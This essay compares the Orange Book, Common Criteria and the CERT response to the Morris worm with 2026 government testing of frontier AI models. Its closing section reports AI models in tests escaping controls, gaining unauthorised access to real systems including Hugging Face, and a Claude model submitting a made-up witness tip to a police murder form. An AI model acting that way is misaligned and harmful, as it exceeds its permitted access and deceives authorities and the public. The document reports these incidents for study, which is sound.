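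In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced new priorities. Lindsey (2026) acknowledges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to obtain. The team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour as it happens and finding its causes. This is urgent partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to supervise by reading their output. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses them to monitor its models, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

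Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither team has shown that a complete account is impossible, but both have excellent access to large models and now think their time is better spent on other things. For the next few years, anyone who wants a mathematical guarantee about a large network will probably have to treat it as a black box and check its actions. That may be enough for a grid controller, whose actions are few and have measurable effects.

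### Are theorists joining?

Work on proof attracted some very able computer scientists to computer security, and alignment is starting to attract people of similar standing. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) has 17 authors, including Joseph Halpern of Cornell, who is known for mathematical theories of knowledge and causation. Jeannette Wing of Columbia, Clark Barrett of Stanford and Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley are also authors, and all three have long records in formal methods. Their research is better evidence of commitment than their names on a position paper. Halpern has worked on a formal definition of harm, which is part of the specification problem, and Seshia has published principles for applying formal methods to AI.

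Cryptographers also work on guarantees for AI systems. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, is an author of a paper on models that prove to a checking program that their answers are correct. Alessandro Chiesa of the Swiss university EPFL and Miranda Christ of MIT helped to develop FlashProve, a system described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve attaches a cryptographic proof to an answer, showing that a particular model produced it. Without such a proof, a customer has no dependable way to tell whether the answer came from a cheaper model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proof takes an extra 70 to 95 times the computing needed for the answer. The proof could let an inspector confirm that a company is using the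 model it submitted for testing, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers are honest.

Buzzard called the Fermat proof an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement", which shows respect for AI as a mathematical tool but not for alignment research. Much of the other work also concerns questions that theorists could already state exactly, such as which model ran or whether an answer is correct.

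Alignment experts have not put theory first. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security by importance and by how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Six of the ten areas with the highest combined scores were about better tests for dangerous abilities. Respondents considered some subjects, including a deep understanding of how models work, important but too hard for that budget. However, only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, some areas had just three or four ratings, and the two-year limit puts theory at a disadvantage. The Alignment Journal, by contrast, favors theoretical work. But for now, a young theorist who wants a university post will probably gain more from a new result in cryptography than from a good definition of harm, which many mathematicians would regard as philosophy.

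## The Orange Book and government testing of commercial products

Government contractors built KSOS, SCOMP and the other secure systems of the 1970s, and few ordinary customers ever used them. Late in the decade, Steve Walker changed the Defense Department's approach. Under the new approach, the department would write security criteria and grade commercial products against them, and manufacturers, hoping for a good grade, would build security into the machines they already sold.

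Nobody has fully explained the change. Lipner found no mention of it in Walker's oral history. Sheila Brand, the Orange Book's main author, traced it to a workshop that Walker attended in 1977, although the workshop's report doesn't explicitly call for grading commercial products. It must have helped that manufacturers disliked the new plan less than the old one. A grade might affect what they built, but it was less intrusive than a government specification.

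Walker considered putting the graders in the civilian standards agency, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The department chose the NSA instead, during what MacKenzie and Pottinger call a "bureaucratic turf war" over security. This meant that an agency that dealt mainly with secret information would judge products that banks and factories also bought. The NSA's grading centre opened in 1981 and later became the National Computer Security Center.

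### The grades from D to A1

Grace Nibaldi of MITRE outlined a grading scheme in 1979. The centre circulated a draft with a powder-blue cover in May 1982 and issued the final version, with an orange cover, on 15 August 1983. Each grade above D, the lowest, included the requirements of the grades below it and added more.

| Grade | Main additions | Example that officials gave in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
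| D | None | Products that nobody had evaluated |
| C1 | Users log in and can keep other users out of their files | Unix and other mature commercial systems |
| C2 | The system records what each user does, and leaves no old data in storage that it reuses | RACF, ACF2 and Top Secret, all add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Data carries classification labels, and the system enforces rules that users can't override | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS 3 |
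| B2 | The developer provides a formal model of the security rules and looks for covert channels | Multics, as the Pentagon's data centre used it |
| B3 | The critical software is a true reference monitor, small enough to analyse | The Multics that Project Guardian would have produced |
| A1 | The developer specifies the design formally and proves that it follows the model | SCOMP and KSOS |

The higher grades were based on Bell and LaPadula's model. The drafts included a grade above A1, called A2, for systems whose code had been proved correct and whose developers had security clearances. The final version described this level only in outline, as a possible future addition above A1.

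Officials expected manufacturers to start existing products at C2, move on to B1 (which the centre's staff called "mandatory access control training wheels") and then attempt the higher grades, which mattered more. The 1982 draft exempted B1 systems from the rule against writing down. The final version restored the rule because programmers would otherwise have had to write their applications differently for B1 and B2 systems. Restoring it was worthwhile only if labels were going to be used nearly everywhere, which the officials assumed.

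### RACF's grade

IBM's RACF controlled access to files on the company's mainframes. The 1982 draft named RACF as a likely C2 product, so IBM had reason to expect that rating, but in 1984 the centre rated it C1.

No available document states the reason, but according to Lipner, people at the time talked mostly about object reuse. Suppose a clerk deletes a file of salaries. The operating system may only mark the file's disk space as free and leave the figures there. If another user creates a file that gets the same space, and reads it before writing anything, they see the salaries. They have broken no access rule, because the old file no longer exists and the new one is theirs. A C2 system had to prevent such leaks, for example by overwriting the space before giving it to another user.

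IBM's engineers thought this would slow the machine too much. But ACF2, a competing add-on for the same mainframes, included the control and received its C2 rating at about the same time.

The scheme worked well here. The requirement was in the published text and dealt with a real leak, and a competitor had shown that a company could meet it and still sell its product. Lipner, who is critical of much else, thinks that reading the Orange Book should have warned IBM. However, the penalty was mild, because IBM could still sell RACF to anyone content with a C1 rating.

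### Disputes over the wording

Most disagreements were harder to settle. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together since the 1970s and knew what they meant by their terms. The teams who graded products had only the text, and the centre had removed the examples of real systems from the later drafts.

C2 required access controls on "named objects", such as files and programs. It was unclear whether a message channel between two running programs was a named object. If it was, the manufacturer had to add permissions and records for every such channel. It was also unclear how far the rules on logging in applied to machine-room operators, who could pick up the disks and printouts without logging in.

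In 1985 the centre opened an online forum for these questions, and evaluators and manufacturers posted more than 2,500 entries over the next fifteen years. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". That definition gave manufacturers no way to know when their work was finished. The evaluators required one company to isolate the security software on a computer used only for administration, even though no hostile user or program could reach that computer. A former employee told Lipner that the evaluators made up an interpretation when a product didn't fit their idea of how a system should work.

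Documentation caused similar trouble. The Orange Book required little of it at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on full descriptions of the design. They had a fair argument, since they couldn't grade a system they didn't understand. Manufacturers hired people to write documents for the evaluators, but the manufacturers' own programmers didn't use them.

### "C2 by '92"

Lipner's count of completed evaluations shows how few products climbed the scale.

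| Grade | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 56 |

These figures make the scheme look more successful than it was, because they count successive versions of some products separately. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or above.

The main reason was a lack of customers. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, and gave it away to a security company that Walker founded. In 1990 Digital Equipment abandoned the last attempt by a major manufacturer to earn a high grade because it thought the market was too small. Businesses didn't want classification labels, and a system built on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable in a trial of military email.

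The NSA didn't always wait for a completed evaluation before adopting a system itself. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls working on a machine that passed email between classified and less classified networks. Its developers designed it for an A1 rating and expected the NSA to pay for the evaluation, but the agency wasn't ready to pay when the time came, so they never completed it. The NSA adopted the machine anyway because it found the developers' security argument convincing.

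The government then settled for C2, which officials in 1983 had seen as a starting point for manufacturers. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". The number of evaluations rose to a peak of 17 in 1994. Most manufacturers got their standard operating systems rated C2, so government buyers could soon hardly find one without the rating.

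### The Common Criteria

The centre graded only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. By 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain had merged theirs, and the American centre had issued a separate volume for networks. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) compares the rival criteria. A manufacturer that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through two evaluations. Governments signed a joint replacement, the Common Criteria, in 1999. By 2015 seventeen countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

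At first the new evaluations were much like the old ones, with the same heavy documentation and frequent interpretations. Meanwhile, independent bug finders had begun to publish flaws in commercial software, and it became clear that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. Lipner's source for this is a 2008 talk at the Common Criteria's own conference, so the admission came from inside the scheme. The comparison isn't controlled, because manufacturers put their most popular products through evaluation and attackers also search popular products hardest. Evaluation might therefore have done some good that doesn't show up in the record of attacks. But after two decades and a great deal of money, nobody could identify any such benefit.

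Murdoch's *How Certification Systems Fail* describes a similar pattern in the payments industry, which uses the Common Criteria for cash machines and shop card terminals. Certification is slow and expensive, yet people regularly find flaws in the certified equipment, some of which are easy to exploit.

The countries in the scheme eventually concluded that the detailed examinations had brought no benefit, and turned to narrow tests of whether particular security features work. In 2014 the centre's American successor announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, wasn't worth its cost.

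### Whether the scheme was worth it

Lipner concludes that the negatives appear to outweigh the positives. The government was too small a customer to change how manufacturers built their products, and neither it nor anyone else much valued the changes the Orange Book demanded. The criteria also drew researchers into unproductive work on labels, formal models of labels and other topics. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's programme for writing secure software, which took a different approach to the same problem. He therefore knows both approaches from the inside and may somewhat prefer the second.

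In the scheme's favour, logins, audit records and user-controlled permissions are now standard, and most major manufacturers put their systems through C2. Lipner accepts that the scheme made manufacturers more aware of security, but leaves open whether they would have added these features anyway. Schaefer, who helped to write the criteria, says they distilled what many researchers considered the soundest proven principles. *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013) also praises the criteria for packaging features with evidence, but admits that the fixed packages suited some kinds of product badly.

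The scheme did more for the field's standing than for the security of the products. Manufacturers hired people to work full-time on security and evaluation, which created jobs in the field outside the Defense Department. The seminars that Walker's office started in 1979 grew into the National Computer Security Conference, where officials, manufacturers and academics met until 2000. The Orange Book also gave people who disagreed about named objects a common text to refer to. A young field could gain a good deal from a testing scheme even if its technical value is doubtful, provided that outsiders can read the criteria and argue with the people who apply them.

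### Who tests frontier models

Two government institutes test the most capable AI models. Britain's AISI is the larger and also funds alignment research. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the agency Walker had considered for the Orange Book.

Both institutes depend on the companies' consent. In May 2026 CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so every major American developer had volunteered. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, and companies sometimes supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do without them (SecureWorld, *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security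 Reviews*). Microsoft signed with both institutes and agreed to joint work on testing its models and assessing their safeguards (Microsoft, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, 2026).

CAISI, the American institute, is much weaker than AISI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI has about $15 million in funding for 2026, while AISI has nearly six times as much money and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, but these details are easy to check.) CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026. Chris Fall replaced him and left three months later,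 according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

### The NSA's second testing scheme

When CAISI signed its agreements, a spokesman for the software industry praised it as the right part of government to do such work. A month later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The order gave the most important decision to the NSA's director, who determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

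*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) points out to clients that the order selects an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST, which the order mentions only as one of those to consult. The government made the same choice in 1981, for a similar reason. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models thoroughly.

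Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers can decline to share a model early but can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. By August the agency wanted access to "all" models, though its deputy director didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The White House's scheme for testing AI models is far more secret than the Orange Book scheme. Anyone could read the Orange Book and work out why RACF had missed a C2 rating. The White House settled the details of its tests in August 2026 without explaining what it would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). In September it still hadn't published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

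| | Orange Book centre | AISI and CAISI | NSA under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over the maker | None; makers applied for a grade | None; developers agree to testing | None in the order; early access is voluntary |
| Criteria | Published | The institutes' own tests, with no public grades | Classified |
| What outsiders learn | The grade | Some findings, often through the developer's own report | Whatever the government decides to share |
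| Formal result of doing badly | A lower grade | The developer decides what to fix | The model counts as "covered" |

Secrecy has a good justification here that it lacked in 1983. A detailed test of whether a model can break into a power station's computers would help anyone who wanted to train a model to do it, and developers who knew the questions could train their models to do well or badly on them. But the government could keep the questions secret and still let outsiders check how it grades the models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres assess the standard, since they have secure premises and take no money from AI developers. One centre it suggests is MITRE,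 which did much of the early work on the Orange Book.

In June 2026 officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let it resume. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help every later researcher, and recalled that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. The halt is a loss for alignment and its neighbouring fields, because researchers can't build on results they never see, and the Orange Book built a community through published criteria and open argument.

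### What follows a bad result

The order expressly creates no licensing system, so a developer can in principle ignore a bad result, but the American government has acted against models by other means.

In June 2026, ten days after the order, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When that failed, the Commerce Department required a licence for any export or transfer of them (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). The directive, which the government didn't publish, cited national security and barred access by anyone who wasn't an American national (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026)). Anthropic disabled access to both models. Two weeks later, the department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos again (Tech Policy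 Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the block. According to Transformer, these tests had little influence, and the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. VandeHei reports that the administration has since rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he likens to a secret regulatory regime. He names none of the models, and no other outlet has confirmed the report.

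Lipner blamed the Orange Book's failure on the government's weakness as a customer. The government of 2026 has much more leverage over AI developers, because it can stop a release without buying anything. But a manufacturer in 1984 could read the requirements, fix the fault and apply again, whereas a developer whose model the government blocks may not know which test result led to the block, or whether any did. This makes it hard to justify paying for better safety work as a way to avoid a block.

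Britain's AISI has no regulatory powers and relies on persuasion, but it works closely with the country's cyber security agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Developers' own reports show that they take its findings seriously. This resembles how cybersecurity testing came to work after the Orange Book, with testers looking for weaknesses and manufacturers repairing them. However, a company in a hurry may still release a model despite the institute's findings.

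### The moment a scheme is born

Many experts in the 1970s were sure that the way to make computers secure was to set standards and test systems against them. Baker thinks sixty years of trying have produced nothing better, and attributes the failures more to politics and policy than to technology. The Orange Book largely supports that explanation. It reflected a great deal of knowledge about operating systems but was wrong about what customers would buy.

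Baker's most useful warning for AI is that the early choices in a testing scheme carry the "DNA" of their historical moment. The Orange Book carried the military's 1970 concern about classified files into evaluations of the 1990s, when most customers used networks of personal computers and had different concerns. Microsoft commissioned Baker's paper along with studies of seven other fields, from aviation to medicines, and the experts Baker worked with agreed that early choices about testing are hard to undo.

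The order of June 2026 also reflects the circumstances in which it was written. AI models had just become very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the order's benchmark measures only that ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the tests may miss important models if the criteria are narrow, if developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short. Even perfect tests would show the government only how much damage a model could do in the wrong hands, not whether the model does what its developers and users intend.

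### From safety to security

Both institutions had changed their names by then. The British government renamed AISI in February 2025 and announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber attacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute had been founded in November 2023 under President Biden. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave it a name that included neither "safety" nor "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026)).

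The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in American policy from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats. Alignment researchers might reasonably see this as a loss of standing, since most of them worked under the word "safety" and two governments had dropped it.

The work changed less than the names. CAISI went on testing frontier models much as it had under Biden, and Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, still leads its safety work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a joint testing group that began under the old name and kept growing under the new one. AISI launched the Alignment Project five months after it became a security institute, and framed the first of its research questions in terms of collective security. Frickel and Gross would recognise the tactic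 of describing a new field's problems in terms its sponsors already accept. It seems to have worked in Britain, where the institute has its own research funding. In the United States, the NSA's benchmark is an official test of hacking ability, but there is no equivalent for alignment.

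## The Morris worm and the first emergency response team

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program on the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, most of them used by researchers. Slayton and Clarke (2020) write in *Trusting Infrastructure* that Morris meant it as a harmless experiment. The program was a worm, although most people at the time called it a virus. By midnight it had reached more than a thousand computers and was making many of them too slow to use.

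William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA explained how it worked in a memo included in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). The worm had four ways of getting into a machine:

- It sent a message to sendmail, a program that handles mail. The author of sendmail had left a testing feature switched on, so a message with a special flag made the machine run the contents as a program.
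- It sent an overlong line of text to fingerd, a program that answers questions about a machine's users. The excess text overwrote nearby memory, and the machine began to run the worm's instructions.
- It guessed passwords by trying variations on users' names, a list of likely choices and the words in the machine's spelling dictionary.
- Once it had a user's account, it moved on to any other machine that let that user in without a password.

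The worm often infected the same machine many times, and the copies used up the machine's capacity. It deleted no files and stole no data. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, cites experts who thought a few changes would have let the worm erase files or alter them unnoticed for weeks.

Both programming errors were in ordinary service programs outside the operating system's kernel. Scherlis and Squires therefore guessed that even a machine with a kernel good enough for the Orange Book's highest grades would have spread the worm, although its protected data would have been safe. The Orange Book had concentrated on keeping data secret, and the worm did harm without reading secret data.

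### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Nobody made an official count of the infected machines, partly because no organisation was responsible for the Internet as a whole. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from a television interview. Eichin and Rochlis (1988), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, recall that two of their colleagues at MIT told a Boston camera crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected about 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. The 10 percent was "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole Internet to get 6,000, which many gave as a minimum.

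The worm could infect only two makes of computer running certain versions of the Unix operating system, and these machines made up a different share of computers at other sites than at MIT. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated that there were between 1,000 and 3,000 infected computers and that the cost was between $100,000 and $10 million, though this cost range is too wide to be much use. Two government laboratories calculated their own losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time.

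### Friends on the telephone

University programmers stopped the worm in about two days. Staff at Berkeley, whose version of Unix the worm attacked, sent out the first fix at about six on Thursday morning. Groups at Berkeley and MIT then worked backwards from the worm's machine code to find out what it did. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University started a mailing list that reached most of the people who needed it. By Friday evening most sites were free of the worm.

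All this depended on people knowing one another. When the MIT group called Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange results, they had trouble convincing the person who answered that they weren't the attacker. They gave him an MIT number listed in the network's directory so he could check who they were, but he never used it.

People outside this circle had a harder time. According to the Department of Defense, Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had no Unix specialist, received conflicting advice and couldn't tell which repairs were reliable. Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the Internet, but this also cut them off from news of the repairs. A programmer at Harvard sent out an accurate warning in the early hours of Thursday, but it took more than a day to reach MIT.

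### From the worm to CERT in five weeks

On 8 November the NSA's computer security centre, which ran the Orange Book gradings, brought together more than 75 researchers and officials to review the attack. They agreed unanimously on eleven recommendations, including a coordination centre, a response team and a bank of telephone lines for sending out repairs if the Internet failed. They also advised the government to stay on good terms with the "old boy network" of computer scientists, because they had beaten the worm with little help from officials. Eichin and Rochlis, who attended, found the recommendations hard to object to but doubted they would work. They also noticed that no manufacturers had come.

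The NSA might have been an awkward home for the new team, because a response team relies on people at affected sites to report their problems voluntarily. The day after the review, a programmer at Purdue made a partly decoded copy of the worm available. The NSA's centre telephoned several people there to have it removed, and the matter reached the university's president before someone deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis thought that the copy mattered little, since any infected site could produce one, and that the centre had pushed people around.

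DARPA was already working on its own team. Scherlis and Squires had spent 72 hours answering calls about the worm and did not want to do it again. On 8 November they proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team" to their director. The team would have had senior officers at the top, working officials in the middle, and a rotating group of elite programmers, whose appointment would be an honour.

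According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel on 14 November. Druffel headed the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and the two men agreed, with only a handshake, to start a team there.

Fields also sat on a Pentagon review team that met the same day. The team recommended a national centre, to be designed by the NSA's computer security centre and NIST, and named the Pittsburgh project as the model. DARPA announced its prototype, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), on 6 December. The first call came that night from a federal laboratory on the West Coast with an intruder in its computers, and the case took ten days. The Pentagon took longer over the national centre, and on 12 December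 the deputy defence secretary's office was still asking for someone to review the press release.

### What the team did

CERT promised a single point of contact, available at any hour. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) argued that no organisation could employ experts on every kind of computer, so the Pittsburgh office would coordinate experts who worked elsewhere. By mid-1989 the office had five people and could call on more than 100 specialists. It could recommend actions to a site but had no authority to require them.

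Most of the first staff had not helped stop the worm, and some had never worked in computer security. Mark Zajicek, an engineer, answered the telephone, wrote down the details and passed them to someone with the right technical knowledge. Georgia Killcrece, the director's administrative assistant, saw how this worked, decided she could do it too, and later became a leader in helping other teams start. The Software Engineering Institute's magazine article *CERT* (1990) explains that site managers often found communication and coordination harder than the technical problems.

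CERT also dealt with manufacturers, who were slow to repair known flaws. In October 1988 Berkeley had issued a repair for a flaw in a file transfer program. Over the next two months intruders used that flaw to enter several sites. One of them, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had repaired its Berkeley systems, but the manufacturer of its other machines had not yet supplied a repair. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw is, so sites need to install the repair before attackers use the flaw. One manufacturer told GAO that it needed about twelve versions of each repair and that sending them to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars.

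### From personal trust to accreditation

CERT's founders expected other networks to set up their own teams, and several American agencies soon did. The teams then had to work with one another. In 1989 a second worm, WANK, spread through a different international network. Scientists at several sites analysed it separately and made small mistakes that kept them from realising they all had the same worm. In 1990 CERT and ten other teams formed an association, which became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. It had 21 members, five of them from outside the United States, when NIST announced it publicly in March 1993.

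FIRST's members needed to trust one another because a team that reports a break-in reveals its own weaknesses. At first they trusted one another because they had met. Slayton and Clarke show how that trust became harder to maintain as the Internet grew. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, and 39 percent of them were commercial, the largest share of any sector. These companies competed with one another and owed confidentiality to paying customers.

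The members responded by formalizing some of what they knew about one another. To join, a new team needed a nomination from an existing member and approval from two-thirds of FIRST's steering committee. In 1998 an Internet standards group published guidelines on what a response team should tell the public about itself, such as whom it served and which incidents it handled. CERT published a handbook six months later.

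A team could agree to the rules without following them, so European teams added a check. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski and Don Stikvoort, who had helped start the German and Dutch academic teams, designed a service called Trusted Introducer. It listed any team that was known to be genuine and, for a fee, accredited those whose practices it had checked. The service opened in September 2000, and by 2006 it listed 92 teams and had accredited 48.

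The service still relied on personal trust. The European research networks had invited bids to run it, but the only bid came from Kossakowski's and Stikvoort's own companies, which were still running it in 2020. Other teams accepted this because they knew the two men. Personal relationships mattered in training too. A two-day European course taught new staff the shared procedures, and participants soon asked for more time to get to know one another, so the organisers added a social event on the Friday night.

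An attempt to automate the exchange of reports was less successful. The common format, IODEF, gained so many options as more people contributed that Stikvoort said, "I could define my mother-in-law using IODEF". Two teams had to agree in detail on what each entry meant before they could use it, and they generally did so with partners they already trusted. Accreditation and procedures let strangers begin working together, which was enough for the system to grow. By 2015 there were 316 response teams in 69 countries.

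### Why this incident and not an earlier one

Break-ins were not new in 1988. Tiger teams had been breaking into military systems since the early 1970s. Clifford Stoll, who helped fight the worm from Harvard, had spent months in 1986 and 1987 tracking a spy through American military computers and had struggled to interest federal agencies. More people noticed the worm than these earlier break-ins. It also struck a community with a rich sponsor and capable experts, and someone soon proposed a modest remedy. Any of these might explain why the worm led to a lasting institution.

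The worm's visibility probably explains the speed of the response. A spy tries not to disturb anyone, but the worm interrupted work across the country in a single night, and about ten television crews came to MIT's press conference. Attention alone had not been enough, though. In May 1988, a rumour of a coming virus, which turned out to be a hoax, caused frantic defensive work in the same community, but nobody set up a response team. Later teams were founded without much publicity. In 1992, intruders used computers at three Australian universities to attack government sites in America and Europe. Few people outside those sites would have noticed, but the universities founded a national team, AusCERT.

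DARPA's money and position mattered a good deal. DARPA had sponsored the Internet and already funded the institute in Pittsburgh, so it could start a team without a new law or a long negotiation. Australian universities started AusCERT without a sponsor, on a very small budget, because the government refused to pay for it. But they still had to keep a sponsor satisfied, since NASA was subsidising Australia's connection to the Internet, and they feared for their research funding if the attacks continued.

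The experts were essential to stopping the worm, but they are a weaker explanation for CERT, since they had been in place for years and most of them never joined it. They contributed mainly by being willing to be called in an emergency. This made the team cheap, because CERT didn't need to employ the people who would solve the hardest problems and could open with four part-time staff.

CERT made progress mainly because it required almost nothing of anyone except DARPA and the institute. Manufacturers could go on selling the same products, and no site had to obey it. Other remedies for the same weaknesses required many more people to act, and they made much less progress.

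| Remedy | Who had to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A telephone line with experts on call | DARPA and one research centre | It opened within five weeks |
| Prompt repairs for known flaws | Every manufacturer, at its own expense | Several had supplied none more than a month after the worm |
| Better passwords and up-to-date software | The managers of each site, often researchers doing the job part-time | Some sites left repairs uninstalled |

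These are only a few cases, and AusCERT had CERT's example to follow and help from CERT's staff. But the pattern is clear enough to be useful to people planning AI incident reporting. Scherlis and Squires had a written proposal six days after the worm appeared. A proposal written before an incident would be better still, provided that one willing sponsor could start what it proposes.

### What the worm did not change

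In June 1989 GAO supported the new response teams but didn't think they were enough. It wanted the president's science adviser to organise a group of federal agencies that would set security policy for the whole Internet. Such a group could have decided, for example, how manufacturers should distribute repairs, whereas CERT could only discuss this with them.

"Computers at Risk", a 1991 study by the National Research Council, set out a more ambitious plan. DARPA had requested the study in the same autumn as the worm, wanting an agenda for research, engineering and policy that would give the country more trustworthy computers by the end of the century. The study had much the same sponsor as CERT and at least as much expertise, since its sixteen committee members included Willis Ware and Steve Walker.

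The committee proposed a common set of security principles for computer systems and a new private foundation to maintain them and evaluate products. Nobody created the foundation. It would have needed steady support from government and industry, and manufacturers would have had to change what they built. In an appendix, the National Academies cautioned that none of the response teams had yet faced an emergency on the scale of the worm.

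By the end of the century the country had many more response teams, but its computers were still easy to attack. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus spread by email and affected most federal agencies. GAO's *Information Security* (2000) found that the government had failed to detect the virus early and warn agencies about it. The Morris worm had led to a better way of responding to attacks, but it hadn't given manufacturers much reason to prevent them. As Slayton and Clarke point out, customers can't easily judge how secure a product is, so a manufacturer gains little by spending more on security.

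### A profession more than a science

Slayton and Clarke describe the response teams as "largely distinct" from most computer security researchers. The teams encouraged good practice and followed set procedures, and research was a small part of their work. CERT's handbook advised managers that a recruit's willingness to follow procedures and deal professionally with callers mattered far more than technical experience. Several early leaders left universities and government to join or found private companies, so people could make a career of this work.

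Response teams and researchers did have some contact. Eichin and Rochlis presented a version of their analysis at the IEEE's security symposium in 1989. John Howard, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, used all the incidents CERT handled from 1989 to 1995 to develop a standard way of classifying attacks. His work was useful to response teams, which needed common terms, and to researchers, who needed data.

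The worm therefore did more for jobs and credentials than for research. The Pentagon's review had also called for more research, but serious researchers were still scarce when William Wulf counted them thirteen years later. A serious AI accident might likewise create work for people who monitor systems and handle emergencies, but do much less for those trying to understand why models become misaligned. Alignment researchers could use the records such people keep, as Howard used CERT's, but they would be unwise to count on an accident to fund their own work.

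## The AI incidents of 2026 and the institutions that followed

In the second half of 2026, the leading AI companies reported a series of incidents in which their models took actions on real computer systems that nobody had asked for. The first report came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their controls and broken into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models accessed a limited amount of private data. The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the search found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. Britain's AISI then reported another case involving a Claude model in its own testing.

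### A false tip to the police

On 18 July an automated test at Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for the public to send information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe anyone.

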